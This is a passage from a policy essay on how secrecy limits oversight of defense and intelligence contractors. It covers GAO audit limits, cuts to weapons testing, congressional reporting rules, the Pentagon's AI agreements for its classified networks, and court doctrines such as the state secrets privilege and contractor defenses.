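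Congress might first hear about the deal when it moves from prototype to production. A company that the Pentagon chose competitively and that completes its prototype can receive the production contract without another competition. The Pentagon must notify the defense committees when it awards such a contract for more than $100 million. By then the model may already be running on the classified network, and the supplier may be hard to replace.

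### Where intelligence secrecy stops GAO

The same company may also sell its model to an intelligence agency. In 2011 the director of national intelligence issued Intelligence Community Directive 114, under which agencies are to cooperate with GAO but generally withhold information for reviews of "core" intelligence activities, including intelligence collection, analysis, counterintelligence operations and funding. GAO can still study matters such as how the agencies count their contractors, but it would have much more trouble finding out whether an AI model that sorts intercepted messages works or whether the agency overpaid for it.

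The Government Accountability Office (GAO) may audit spending that an agency documents with only an official's certification instead of ordinary receipts, but under the U.S. Code the president can exempt sensitive intelligence transactions if an audit would expose identifying details. GAO also cannot subpoena records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence.

The directive rests on the reasonable argument that Congress set up special committees to oversee intelligence, and that sharing secrets with a second body creates another place where they could leak. But GAO's staff hold clearances and have handled secret weapons programs for decades. The intelligence committees also have small staffs, and they lose the help of professional auditors on the subjects where outsiders can help least. For an AI model, the limit can depend on who is using it, so GAO could examine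 the Army's use of a model to manage spare parts but generally not an intelligence agency's use of the same model to identify surveillance targets.

### Testing the work

Financial audits cannot show whether a classified system is safe or effective, and the office responsible for checking that has lost much of its staff. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office, which is the independent weapons tester, to cut its authorized civilian positions from 126 to 30. It was back up to 45 by September 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Hegseth predicted in his memo that the changes would save $300 million a year and make the military more efficient. The office closed two directorates, one of which had handled emerging technologies.

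GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on June 30, found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. The remaining staff had more programs than they could handle, some in fields they did not know, and told GAO that this made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. A contractor manages the test data repository, so a halt to a support contract disrupted the office's access to the data for about two months. The office also lost secure workspace, which made it harder to oversee classified programs. GAO asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee classified programs.

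The oversight list fell from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programs left because they had finished testing or the military had canceled or merged them, so the cuts do not explain the whole drop. In February 2026 the list included only 15 of about 110 programs on the Pentagon's "middle tier" pathway, a fast route for prototypes and early production. Staff feared that the military services could use this route to avoid legally required tests. GAO identified a risk but did not report a case in which a faulty weapon reached troops because of the cuts.

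The public also has less access to the results. On July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. The Pentagon called this an operational security measure. The law requires the office to send Congress an unclassified annual report, and POGO argued that another law requires the Pentagon to post it online. In mid-August, POGO could still find many of the reports at their old addresses, and it published its own copies.

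AI models are especially hard to test from the outside. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out a sensible method for testing military AI, including systems in special access programs. Testers keep a set of test data that the developer never sees, so the developer cannot train the model on it. They also need the training data, the model's design and its trained parameters to check the developer's claims about performance. Without these, testers can still grade the model's answers, but they will find it harder to tell whether it has solved a problem or memorized something similar.

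The manual tells testers to work with the program manager to get access to this information through the contract, but it gives them no right to it. AI companies often regard their training methods and parameters as their most valuable secrets, and a program manager in a hurry may not insist on access. Testers therefore need to be involved while the parties are still negotiating. GAO has separately recommended that the military involve testers in planning how it will buy weapons.

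A more basic gap is that the December 2024 manual excludes generative AI, the type of model that the four companies supplied in 2025, until testing methods for it mature. These models are hard to test because they can answer the same question differently each time and perform an almost unlimited range of tasks. The Pentagon signed the agreements before the methods were ready. According to *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025), the testing office's annual report had warned months before the cuts that testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate weapons against technologies such as AI.

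### Did audits keep good companies away?

Reformers argue that the old rules against overcharging drove away firms that might have charged less or built something better. A software company that sells at a fixed price has no reason of its own to track costs the way the government wants, and a mistake in doing so could bring a fraud investigation, so many companies would sensibly decline the work. The remaining firms would be good at compliance but have few competitors to hold down their prices. Hegseth described the trade-off in November 2025, telling an audience that the department meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk".

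GAO's evidence supports part of this. Companies told GAO that government accounting requirements were among the barriers to defense work. An official at the Space Development Agency, which buys military satellites, said agreements resembling commercial contracts had attracted firms that would not otherwise have worked with the agency. In four consortia GAO examined, nontraditional firms made up 80 to 85% of members and led about 50 to 60% of projects. The Space Force cut two or three months from an expected five-month selection process.

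The evidence is weaker on whether the money reaches newcomers. About 94% of the Pentagon's spending through these agreements between fiscal 2021 and 2024 went to projects that reported significant participation by a nontraditional firm, but the department did not know how much of that money those firms received. Of the ten vendors with the largest totals, four were consortium managers and four were traditional contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. The two nontraditional firms were Microsoft and AstraZeneca, both large, established companies. Companies also complained to GAO about slow contracting and the loss of their intellectual property, problems that lighter audits would not fix.

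Small businesses were already exempt from the cost accounting standards, as were commercial products and fixed-price contracts won in competition. The new exemptions therefore matter most when a larger firm negotiates a price without competition, which is also when the government has the least to compare the price with. Classified work adds to the problem because few firms can bid and outsiders cannot point out that a price looks high.

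Pentagon officials seem to value cost data once large sums are at stake. GAO reviewed 18 weapons programs that had used prototype agreements and found that ten had moved or planned to move to standard contracts before production. Officials said the switch gave them more insight into contractors' costs and reduced the risk of overpaying. The sample is too small to represent all programs, but it suggests a workable compromise of light rules for experiments and full audits for production.

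Section 1826 makes that compromise harder because its exemption depends on the firm rather than the stage of the work. Moving a nontraditional company from a prototype agreement to a standard contract therefore no longer gets an official certified cost data. To require that data, the official needs a senior colleague to approve a waiver, and the department must explain the waiver to Congress.

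## What Congress is told, and by whom

Auditors can find that a program wastes money, but only Congress can refuse to fund it, and members cannot do so if they don't know it exists. The laws that replaced Stimson's wartime discretion each require a government official to report, but none requires the company building the system to report anything.

### Special access programs

The main rule for the Pentagon's special access programs, in *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, dates from 1987. It requires the secretary of defense to send the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers a yearly report that describes each program, its milestones, its cost so far and its probable cost over the next several years. A second report justifies each new program and identifies existing ones with similar technology or a similar mission, which can expose duplication. The Pentagon doesn't need the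 committees' approval to start a program, but it must notify them and then wait 30 days, which gives them time to object.

The required contents do not include the contractor's name, the type of contract or the engineers' own view of the schedule. A committee can ask about these only if it knows enough to do so.

It is unclear whether the law still requires the annual reports. A note in the Code lists both among the requirements that ended on December 31, 2021, though the 30-day rule did not expire. Under the Pentagon's 2024 policy, officials must still prepare special access reports for Congress, so annual reporting has probably continued in some form.

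The secretary may also leave information out of a report if including it would harm national security. He must then give it, with his reasons, to the chair and senior minority member of each committee. Programs handled this way are called "waived." The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2013) put the number of lawmakers who may learn of one at eight. The law also names the two defense appropriations subcommittees, so the number could reach 12 if each panel had different leaders. An earlier Department of Defense directive, replaced in 2024, also let the committees' staff directors learn of waived programs, but it kept all papers on them in the Pentagon's custody.

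The waiver applies to the contents of reports, and the text does not extend it to the 30-day notice. Title 50 of the U.S. Code sets looser rules for the agency that supervises nuclear weapons contractors. The agency's administrator can waive the notice and the waiting period, and then has to inform only the committees' leaders.

Members of the defense committees get access to all the Pentagon's special access programs except waived ones, according to FAS, so well over 100 lawmakers can learn about the programs that aren't waived. Officials have a fair argument that a few programs are too sensitive to share that widely. Congress has also barred the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence from cutting the defense committees off from classified programs they could see when the fiscal 2022 defense act became law, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §119a*.

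### Intelligence and covert action

The House and Senate intelligence committees have a broader right to information. The president must keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones still being planned. Agency heads have a similar duty, subject to the need to protect sensitive sources and methods.

Stricter rules govern covert action, meaning operations to influence events abroad in which the United States hides its role. The president must sign a written finding that the operation is necessary and normally reports it to both intelligence committees before the operation starts. In extraordinary circumstances he can instead tell only the "Gang of Eight", the two party leaders in each chamber and the top member of each party on each committee. For other very sensitive intelligence work, officials sometimes tell only the four committee leaders.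 The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) explains that this custom has no basis in statute.

A finding must name every government agency that will play a significant part and disclose whether any outside party will. But the law does not count government contractors as outside parties for this purpose. The committees could therefore learn that the CIA is running an operation without learning which company is carrying it out.

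A 1974 law led presidents to report covert actions to as many as eight congressional committees. Officials complained that so many people could not keep a secret, and in 1980 Congress cut the number to two. Briefing fewer people probably does reduce leaks, but it also makes it more likely that none of them understands the technology.

### What a member can do with a secret

Lawmakers do not need a security clearance, but their staff do. A House member may have only two cleared personal aides, neither of whom may see sensitive compartmented information, the category that covers much intelligence. Senators also get two, or three if they sit on certain committees. Committees have their own cleared staff, whom the chair selects. Members who are not on the House intelligence committee need its permission to see its classified material. The committee can brief them instead of showing them the documents,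 decide whether they may bring an aide or take notes, and limit access at the executive branch's request.

Gang of Eight briefings have been even more restrictive. According to a 2010 commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, members could not take notes or seek expert advice. After a 2003 briefing on the National Security Agency's warrantless surveillance program, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter. He wrote that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff, so he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the program, which continued anyway. In 2010 Congress began requiring presidents to give written reasons when they limit notice of a covert action to the Gang of Eight.

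A member of Congress who understands the problem may be unable to tell the public. Senator Ron Wyden knew from classified briefings that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. At a public hearing in March 2013, he asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the agency collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir." Wyden could not publicly contradict him without revealing the classified program. The public learned of it that June from Edward Snowden, who worked for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate, but their own chamber can discipline them for a disclosure, and few want to lose their access to classified information.

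Secrecy also removes the usual political rewards for oversight. According to the Cato Institute's commentary, a member who fixes a wasteful secret program cannot rally voters behind the effort or take credit afterward. Many lawmakers reasonably spend their time on other issues until a scandal breaks.

Even committees with a strong interest have struggled to get basic facts about contractors. At a 2014 hearing on intelligence contractors, Senator Thomas Carper, then chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, said "we do not have the full picture" of who they were or why agencies used them, according to FAS's *GAO Oversight of Intelligence Community Contractors* (2016).

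### Why Congress rarely hears from the company

The contractor usually knows the most about whether a secret system works, but it is not free to volunteer that knowledge to Congress. *Air Force SAP Policy Limits Congressional Contacts* (Aftergood, 2011) reports that a December 2010 Air Force rule made it "strictly forbidden" for any company with special access to brief members of Congress or their staff on program material without approval from the Pentagon's special access office. Under a U.S. Air Force directive, officials will review violations and may revoke the offender's access, and a contractor's engineer who loses access could lose their job.

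The rule sensibly prevents firms from using classified briefings to lobby for their own programs, but it also lets the office with the most to lose from bad news control whether Congress gets a second account. Intelligence work has a partial exception. Under a 1996 provision of the U.S. Code, the secrecy agreements that people outside government sign for intelligence activities must allow disclosures to Congress. This protects an employee who decides to speak but does not require the company to disclose anything.

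The Navy's A-12 attack plane shows the risk of relying on a single account. General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas were building the stealth aircraft in a special access program. In April 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that it was on track. Within weeks the companies told the Navy that the plane would be late and would exceed the contract's ceiling price by more than they could absorb. Cheney canceled it in January 1991. He appears to have told Congress what he believed, but he knew less than his contractors. According to the FAS account, the A-12 was one of several failures that brought special access secrecy into disrepute. In 1991 the House Armed Services Committee concluded that the special access system was harming the national security it was supposed to protect.

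Committees can subpoena companies, but the executive branch may try to block them from complying. In 1976 a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T's records of government requests for warrantless wiretaps. The company was ready to comply, but the Justice Department sued to stop it. The federal appeals court in Washington did not rule fully for either side and pressed them to negotiate. It eventually set terms under which the subcommittee could check the government's summaries against a sample of the documents.

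Pentagon employees face tighter control too. In October 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered military and civilian staff, including senior commanders, to clear their contacts with Congress through the department's legislative affairs office. The department said this would give Congress more accurate and consistent answers. It may, but it also makes it harder for a committee aide to call a program manager and ask whether the contractor is in trouble.

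### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress once had far better access. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber. The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of all its activities, a phrase Congress later reused for the intelligence committees. A 1954 law extended the duty to the Defense Department's nuclear work. The committee had its own cleared staff, could hire experts and, unlike other joint committees, could send bills directly to both chambers. In *Government of the Atom* (1963), Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal judged it perhaps the most powerful committee in the history of Congress.

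The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy heard from contractors directly. In 1960 members toured NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a physicist from Los Alamos, which the University of California ran under contract. They found American nuclear weapons on allied aircraft with very few American guards. Their warnings helped persuade the Kennedy administration to put coded locks on the weapons. A short briefing to eight leaders, with no experts present, would probably not have produced that result.

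Critics charge that the committee became a promoter of the program it oversaw. In October 1949 Ernest Lawrence, who directed another University of California laboratory, pressed the committee's chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, to support a hydrogen bomb. McMahon and his staff campaigned for it even though most of the commissioners and their scientific advisers opposed a crash program. The committee later pushed the commission to build power reactors faster. Two of its members, Representative Melvin Price and Senator Clinton Anderson, wrote the Price-Anderson indemnity.

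The charge that the committee was a cheerleader for the atomic program is largely fair. Members joined because they cared about atomic energy, their influence grew with the program, and the contractors who briefed them wanted more work. Waste problems built up at the weapons plants during the three decades when the committee had nearly complete access. But the committee also held public hearings on radioactive fallout in 1957, where it heard from scientists who disputed the commission's reassurances, and some of its advocacy came from a sincere fear of the Soviet Union.

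Sharing secrets more widely also put them at risk. In January 1953 the physicist John Wheeler lost several pages about the hydrogen bomb on an overnight train to Washington. They came from a history by the committee's staff that he was reviewing, and nobody ever found them.

Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Three years later, Congress abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and divided its work among other committees. Oversight became less expert but also more independent of the nuclear program. The House subcommittee that investigated the Rocky Flats plea bargain in 1992, for example, belonged to the science committee, which did not authorize nuclear weapons. The joint committee's record suggests that access to classified information is necessary for oversight but does little good when everyone with access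 wants the program to grow.

### Michaels on informal partnerships

Reporting laws work only when government activity takes a form they cover. In *All the President's Spies* (2008), the UCLA law professor Jon Michaels argued that intelligence agencies had got around these laws by cooperating informally with private companies. After September 11, 2001, telephone companies, FedEx and Western Union gave the government information or other help. Some acted out of patriotism, while others may have hoped for friendlier treatment from regulators.

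According to Michaels, agencies were drawn to these partnerships partly because they were informal. An agency that makes an informal request may need no new program, contract or court order, any of which might alert a committee or a judge. It also needs little money from Congress, because the company already has the data. Michaels wanted Congress to require that overseers learn of these partnerships, and he thought companies could act as gatekeepers by insisting on proper legal authority before they helped.

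The Senate intelligence committee defended the telephone companies in 2007, arguing that they had acted in good faith on written assurances from the government and that exposing them to lawsuits would discourage firms from helping with lawful requests. In 2008 Congress gave the companies immunity. The same law created a formal process for the government to issue directives, which companies can challenge before a secret court. Congress therefore brought part of the practice under law, as Michaels wanted, but gave the companies less reason to be cautious.

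A few congressional leaders knew about the warrantless surveillance program, so the failure of oversight came as much from the limits on their briefings as from the deals with the companies. Jack Goldsmith, a former senior Justice Department lawyer, argued in *Power and Constraint* (2012) that reporters, government lawyers, inspectors general and courts had restrained the presidency after 2001 far more than critics allowed. He was right that much eventually came out, but often years later and through leaks.

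Michaels's argument applies less well to a stealth aircraft than to a shared database, because building an aircraft takes billions of dollars and a written contract, and the Pentagon must eventually ask Congress for the money. The argument applies better to voluntary arrangements with AI companies, since the company has already built the product and both sides can describe their cooperation as informal. Tucker (2026) reported in August, in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures while lawmakers criticized its "ad-hoc" AI strategy.

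### Golden Dome

Golden Dome, the national missile defense system President Trump announced in May 2025, shows how much Congress's knowledge of a program depends on the executive branch needing its money. Several companies are developing the system's orbital interceptors, but the Space Force did not name the companies when it signed the first prototype agreements in November 2025.

Much of the program's early money came through reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority. The money arrived in one large grant, and officials did not first have to defend each part of the plan before the appropriations committees. *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the Pentagon forbade officials to talk about the program in 2025. In January 2026 the defense appropriators complained that they had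 too little budget information to oversee the planned spending.

The Pentagon soon needed Congress again. In May the Congressional Budget Office estimated that Golden Dome could cost as much as $1.2 trillion over 20 years. By August the general in charge was publicly appealing for funding. In October senators were still questioning the system's cost and effectiveness (Novelly, 2026, *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility*). Senator Deb Fischer, a Nebraska Republican, told its supporters that they needed to win over Congress with information and warned them not to count on reconciliation (Defense Daily, *Fischer Says Golden Dome Boosters Need To Increase Capitol Hill Support*).

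In November, Senate appropriators sharply cut the administration's $17 billion request for Golden Dome in a draft bill. The Republican-led committee wrote that relying on reconciliation "threatens" the program's success (Lawrence, *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, 2026). The same week, the program's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said work was continuing with reconciliation money the Pentagon had already committed to contracts (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026).

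Albert Engel got to see Oak Ridge in 1945 by threatening a dispute over money. Appropriators can still make that threat, but it works slowly against a program that has already received several years' funding. Supporters can reasonably reply that missile defense takes years to build and that steady money lets contractors hire people and order parts. They can also point out that Congress itself voted for the reconciliation money, although it gave up much of its leverage by doing so.

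### The eight classified-network agreements

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on its classified networks. They were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. In the announcement, the Pentagon said the technology could support "lawful operational use" but gave few details of the terms.

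Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, had been asking about such deals for weeks. On March 16 she wrote to Hegseth about his decision to give xAI's Grok model access to classified systems, reportedly despite concerns at several agencies, according to her office's *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access* (2026). A week later she wrote to Hegseth about Anthropic and to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about his company's contract.

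Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth again on July 6, complaining that despite earlier requests from Congress, the department had provided no details beyond the standard of lawful use. She asked for the full contract language and whether all eight companies had agreed to the same terms. She also asked how the Pentagon checked targeting information that AI produced, and why it had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model to the public. She requested answers by July 20, unclassified where possible. She also urged seven of the companies to publish their contracts, according to *Warren Presses DoD for Answers on Military AI Contracts* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

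The Pentagon does not appear to have answered the senator's letter publicly, though it may have replied privately, and none of the seven companies appears to have published its full contract in response. The department probably had no legal duty to reply, because a single senator's letter does not have the force of a committee subpoena. In 2017 the Justice Department's legal office took the position that agencies need not answer oversight requests from members who are not acting for a committee. In February the advocacy group Common Cause (2026) had urged committees to summon Hegseth and demand the records themselves.

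The formal reporting duties probably don't apply to the Pentagon's 2025 AI agreements. The Pentagon announced the agreements publicly, so they are not special access programs, although somebody could use the same models inside one. The intelligence committees have a right to know about intelligence uses, but that right does not cover a commander using a model to plan a strike. The Pentagon must notify Congress in advance of its largest prototype agreements, but the 2025 agreements were well below the threshold for notice. Congress could therefore learn about particular secret uses from several officials without anyone having to give it the contracts.

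The most detailed contract language to reach the public came from The Intercept's records lawsuit, not through Congress. Meanwhile, the department kept changing what ran on its classified networks. In September, officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October and described early deployments of models tuned for the military (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October, members of both parties responded with a bill that would require the Pentagon to set new reporting rules for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

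## Lawsuits and whistleblowers

Public records requests, audits and letters from senators all depend on officials to release information. Someone injured by a contractor can sue without permission from the agency that hired it, and an engineer who knows that a secret system fails its tests can tell someone. But the government can often block the lawsuit or the disclosure early, and contractors have defenses of their own.

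### The Totten bar

William Lloyd's estate claimed that President Lincoln had hired him in 1861 to spy in the Confederate states for $200 a month. The government paid Lloyd's expenses but not his salary, and after his death the estate's administrator, Enoch Totten, sued for the money. In *Totten v. United States* (1876), the Supreme Court dismissed the claim without deciding whether the government owed it. The justices reasoned that both parties to such a contract must have known they could never speak of it, and that a lawsuit would expose the secret.

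The Totten bar ends a case before a judge considers any evidence. In *Tenet v. Doe* (2005), the Supreme Court applied it to a couple who said the CIA had promised them lifetime support in return for spying during the Cold War. Outsiders can face a similar obstacle. In 1981 the Court held that judges could not decide whether the Navy had properly studied the environmental risks of storing nuclear weapons at a site in Hawaii, because the Navy could neither admit nor deny that it planned to store any there.

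The bar should rarely matter for a contract the government has announced, such as the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with AI companies. It is much more likely to apply to an unacknowledged special access program, where an unpaid subcontractor might be no better off than Lloyd.

### The state secrets privilege

Most secret programs leave some public trace, so the government more often relies on the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of court when disclosure would harm national security. The leading case arose from the 1948 crash in Georgia of a B-29 bomber carrying secret electronic equipment. The dead included three civilian engineers who worked for contractors. Their widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report.

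In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold its accident report on a bomber crash from the families of men who died in it. Under the ruling, the head of the department must personally consider the matter and formally claim the state secrets privilege, and a judge must then decide whether there is a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets. The judge should not insist on reading the document if the circumstances already show that danger, and the justices did not read the accident report. The families obtained it decades later. It described missing heat shields and poor maintenance and revealed little about the secret equipment. In 2005 an appeals court refused to reopen the case, reasoning that officials in the early Cold War could have worried about revealing details of the bomber itself.

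When the government successfully claims the state secrets privilege, the court excludes the evidence, and the case continues if both sides can proceed without it. Judges dismiss the case if the plaintiff can no longer prove the claim, if the defendant loses a valid defense, or if a trial would risk revealing secrets.

*Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010) was dismissed under the state secrets privilege. Five men alleged that the CIA had secretly flown them to places where interrogators tortured them, and that Jeppesen, a Boeing subsidiary, had planned the flights. They sued only the company, but the government joined the case and asked the judge to dismiss it before Jeppesen had answered the complaint.

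The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, voted six to five to uphold the dismissal of the lawsuit against Jeppesen. The plaintiffs had a good deal of public evidence, including a former employee's account of a manager talking about the CIA flights. The majority was willing to assume they could build a case from it, but thought Jeppesen could not defend itself without revealing what it had or had not done for the CIA. The dissenters would have made the company answer the complaint and then ruled on the evidence piece by piece. The majority acknowledged that its decision could leave wronged people without a judicial remedy, and suggested that the executive branch could compensate them or that Congress could investigate.

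The dissenters had the stronger argument about timing, because nobody yet knew which facts Jeppesen would dispute. The majority's worry about the trial is harder to dismiss, because lawyers cannot cross-examine a witness about a secret program without learning something from the questions the witness refuses to answer.

Courts can also give a contractor's knowledge the same protection as an official's. Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, sought testimony from James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, the contract psychologists who had designed the CIA's interrogation program. In 2022 the Supreme Court blocked questions that would have confirmed whether the CIA had held him in Poland, although a European court had already found that it had. The Court reasoned that their confirmation would amount to confirmation from the CIA.

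Former prisoners sued the psychologists James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen over their work on the CIA's interrogation program. By the time the psychologists settled in 2017, the Senate had published a long summary of its investigation into the program. The government kept some evidence secret but did not ask the judge to dismiss the case. Its choice of whether to seek dismissal therefore strongly affected whether a contractor had to answer for its work. A 2009 Justice Department policy barred officials from claiming the state secrets privilege to hide lawbreaking or embarrassment, but it left enforcement to the department itself.

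### When the government told the contractor to do it

If a case gets past these barriers, the company can still argue that it followed the government's instructions. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the father of a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inward. The contract required it to open outward. The Supreme Court held that a supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government about dangers known to the supplier but not to the government.

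The Court required the warning so that a company would have no reason to keep quiet about a danger. The defense also does not cover everything a contractor sells. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the manufacturer can still be liable for leaving out a safety feature. The defense generally does not cover standard products the government buys off the shelf either.

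Contractors that provide services often invoke *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), in which the Supreme Court protected a company whose government-ordered dikes had washed away part of a family's land. Contractors began to call this protection "derivative sovereign immunity", meaning that they shared the government's own immunity from suit. In *GEO Group v. Menocal*, decided on February 25, 2026, the Supreme Court rejected the idea that the protection works like immunity. GEO runs an immigration detention center in Aurora, Colorado. *SCOTUS Rejects Contractor Immunity Sought by Prison Company* reports that former detainees alleged the company forced some detainees to work without pay under threat of punishment and paid others $1 a day.

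The Court ruled that *Yearsley* gives a contractor a defense to liability, so a company that loses the argument before trial cannot appeal immediately. An early appeal can delay a case for years before the company has to hand over documents or face a jury. According to the law firm FBT Gibbons, the federal government supported the detainees rather than its own contractor.

Two months later, the Supreme Court narrowed contractors' protection in war zones in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). The case concerned Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative who worked at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan under a program that required contractors to hire Afghans. The military knew of his past involvement with the Taliban and approved him anyway. In 2016 he used tools from his job to build a bomb on the base, walked around unescorted for nearly an hour after his shift, and blew himself up near a Veterans Day race.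 The bomb killed five people and permanently disabled Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who had confronted him.

The Army's investigation mainly blamed Fluor, which was supposed to supervise and escort Nayeb. Lower courts dismissed Hencely's suit, reasoning that federal law blocks such claims against contractors supporting combat, even if the company disobeyed the military. The Supreme Court reversed 6–3, holding that a contractor has no such protection when the government neither ordered nor authorized what it did. The Court let Hencely continue his suit but did not decide whether Fluor was negligent.

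Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, predicted that Fluor would blame the Army for letting Nayeb onto the base, and that lawyers would demand sensitive documents and question commanders about wartime decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* notes his concern that the risk of liability could make it harder for the military to use contractors. Congress can protect contractors from liability, and the majority pointed out that Congress had already done so for those in the atomic weapons testing program.

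The *Hencely* ruling helps plaintiffs who can show that the company broke its instructions. Hencely had an Army report to prove it, but somebody hurt by a classified system may never see the instructions. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the frigate USS *Stark*, killing 37 sailors. Some of the families sued General Dynamics and other companies over Phalanx, the automatic gun that was the ship's last defense against missiles. Federal appeals courts dismissed their suits in 1991 and 1992 because deciding whether the gun was defective would have required examining secrets about how it worked, an obstacle that *Hencely* would not have removed.

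### Where the Abu Ghraib verdict stands

CACI, a Virginia company, supplied interrogators to Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, where Americans abused detainees in 2003 and 2004. Three Iraqi men sued the company in 2008. The case survived for 18 years partly because leaked photographs and a military investigation had made the abuse public. In November 2024 a jury found CACI liable for conspiracy to commit torture and cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment. It awarded each man $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, for a total of $42 million.

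The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the verdict 2–1 in March 2026. But by then the men's only remaining claims rested on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in federal court over certain violations of international law. In June the Supreme Court ruled in *Cisco Systems v. Doe* that judges could not create new kinds of claims under that statute. The ruling left only claims over the offenses Congress probably had in mind in 1789, which were piracy, violating a promise of safe passage and infringing the rights of ambassadors.

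The men suing CACI compared the company to pirates who had committed cruelty for profit, without any government's authority and beyond the reach of any foreign state, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026). The Fourth Circuit rejected the argument in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (2026), issued on August 28, reversing the judgment and ordering the trial court to dismiss the case. One judge added that piracy is robbery at sea. The court also dismissed CACI's claim for reimbursement from the United States because there was no longer a judgment to reimburse.

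On November 30 the men asked the Supreme Court to restore the verdict, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict* (2026). The center, which represents them, says *Cisco* left room for this case. The wording of *Cisco* makes that hard to argue, and CACI owes nothing unless the justices accept the argument. Secrecy did not cause this defeat. An American injured by a contractor can still sue under state law, as Hencely did, but foreigners whom a contractor harms abroad now have fewer ways to sue in American courts.

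### When the government and its contractor sue each other

Contractors can also lose the chance to have their claims heard in court. After Dick Cheney canceled the Navy's A-12 stealth plane in 1991, the Navy declared General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas in default and demanded the return of about $1.35 billion. The companies sued, arguing that the government had caused the delays by failing to share what it had learned about stealth technology from earlier secret aircraft.

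The government claimed the state secrets privilege over that knowledge, so the companies could not prove their defense. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the government could not then collect on its own claim as if the defense did not exist. The Court left the parties where they had been on the day the companies sued, so the Navy could not recover its $1.35 billion and the companies could not collect the further $1.2 billion that a trial court had once awarded them. The dispute ended only in 2014, when General Dynamics and Boeing, which had bought McDonnell Douglas, agreed to give the Navy about $400 million in aircraft and ship credits.

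The justices applied the reasoning of *Totten* because both sides had known the contract involved secrets. Large defense companies can plan for the risk that secrecy will prevent a court from settling a dispute. But the rule favors whoever holds the money when the dispute begins. A firm paid as it works may keep the money even if it delivers nothing, while one paid on completion may never get paid. In either case, no court decides who caused the failure, and taxpayers learn little about why they paid billions of dollars for an airplane that never flew.

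### What protection an insider has

Nira Schwartz, an engineer at the contractor TRW, worked on a missile defense sensor meant to tell warheads from decoys. She alleged that TRW fired her for objecting to false claims about the sensor's performance. She sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the government and keep part of the money recovered. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, and a judge dismissed the case in 2003. Most insiders rely on laws that forbid retaliation, and which law applies depends on who employs them.

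| | Federal employee outside the intelligence agencies | Ordinary defense contractor's employee | Intelligence contractor's employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may receive the disclosure** | Almost anyone, including a reporter, if no law forbids the disclosure. Classified information can go only to certain officials, including inspectors general. | Members of Congress, inspectors general, GAO, officials who oversee the contract, law enforcement, courts, or the company's own investigators | Inspectors general, the head of the agency or a designated official, the director of national intelligence, or the congressional intelligence committees |
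| **Who can remedy retaliation** | The Merit Systems Protection Board, often after an investigation by the Office of Special Counsel | The head of the agency that awarded the contract, after an inspector general investigates | The executive branch, under procedures the president sets. A panel of inspectors general can recommend a remedy. |
| **Whether a court can review it** | Yes, a federal appeals court | Yes, including a new trial before a jury if the agency refuses relief or takes too long | Generally no |

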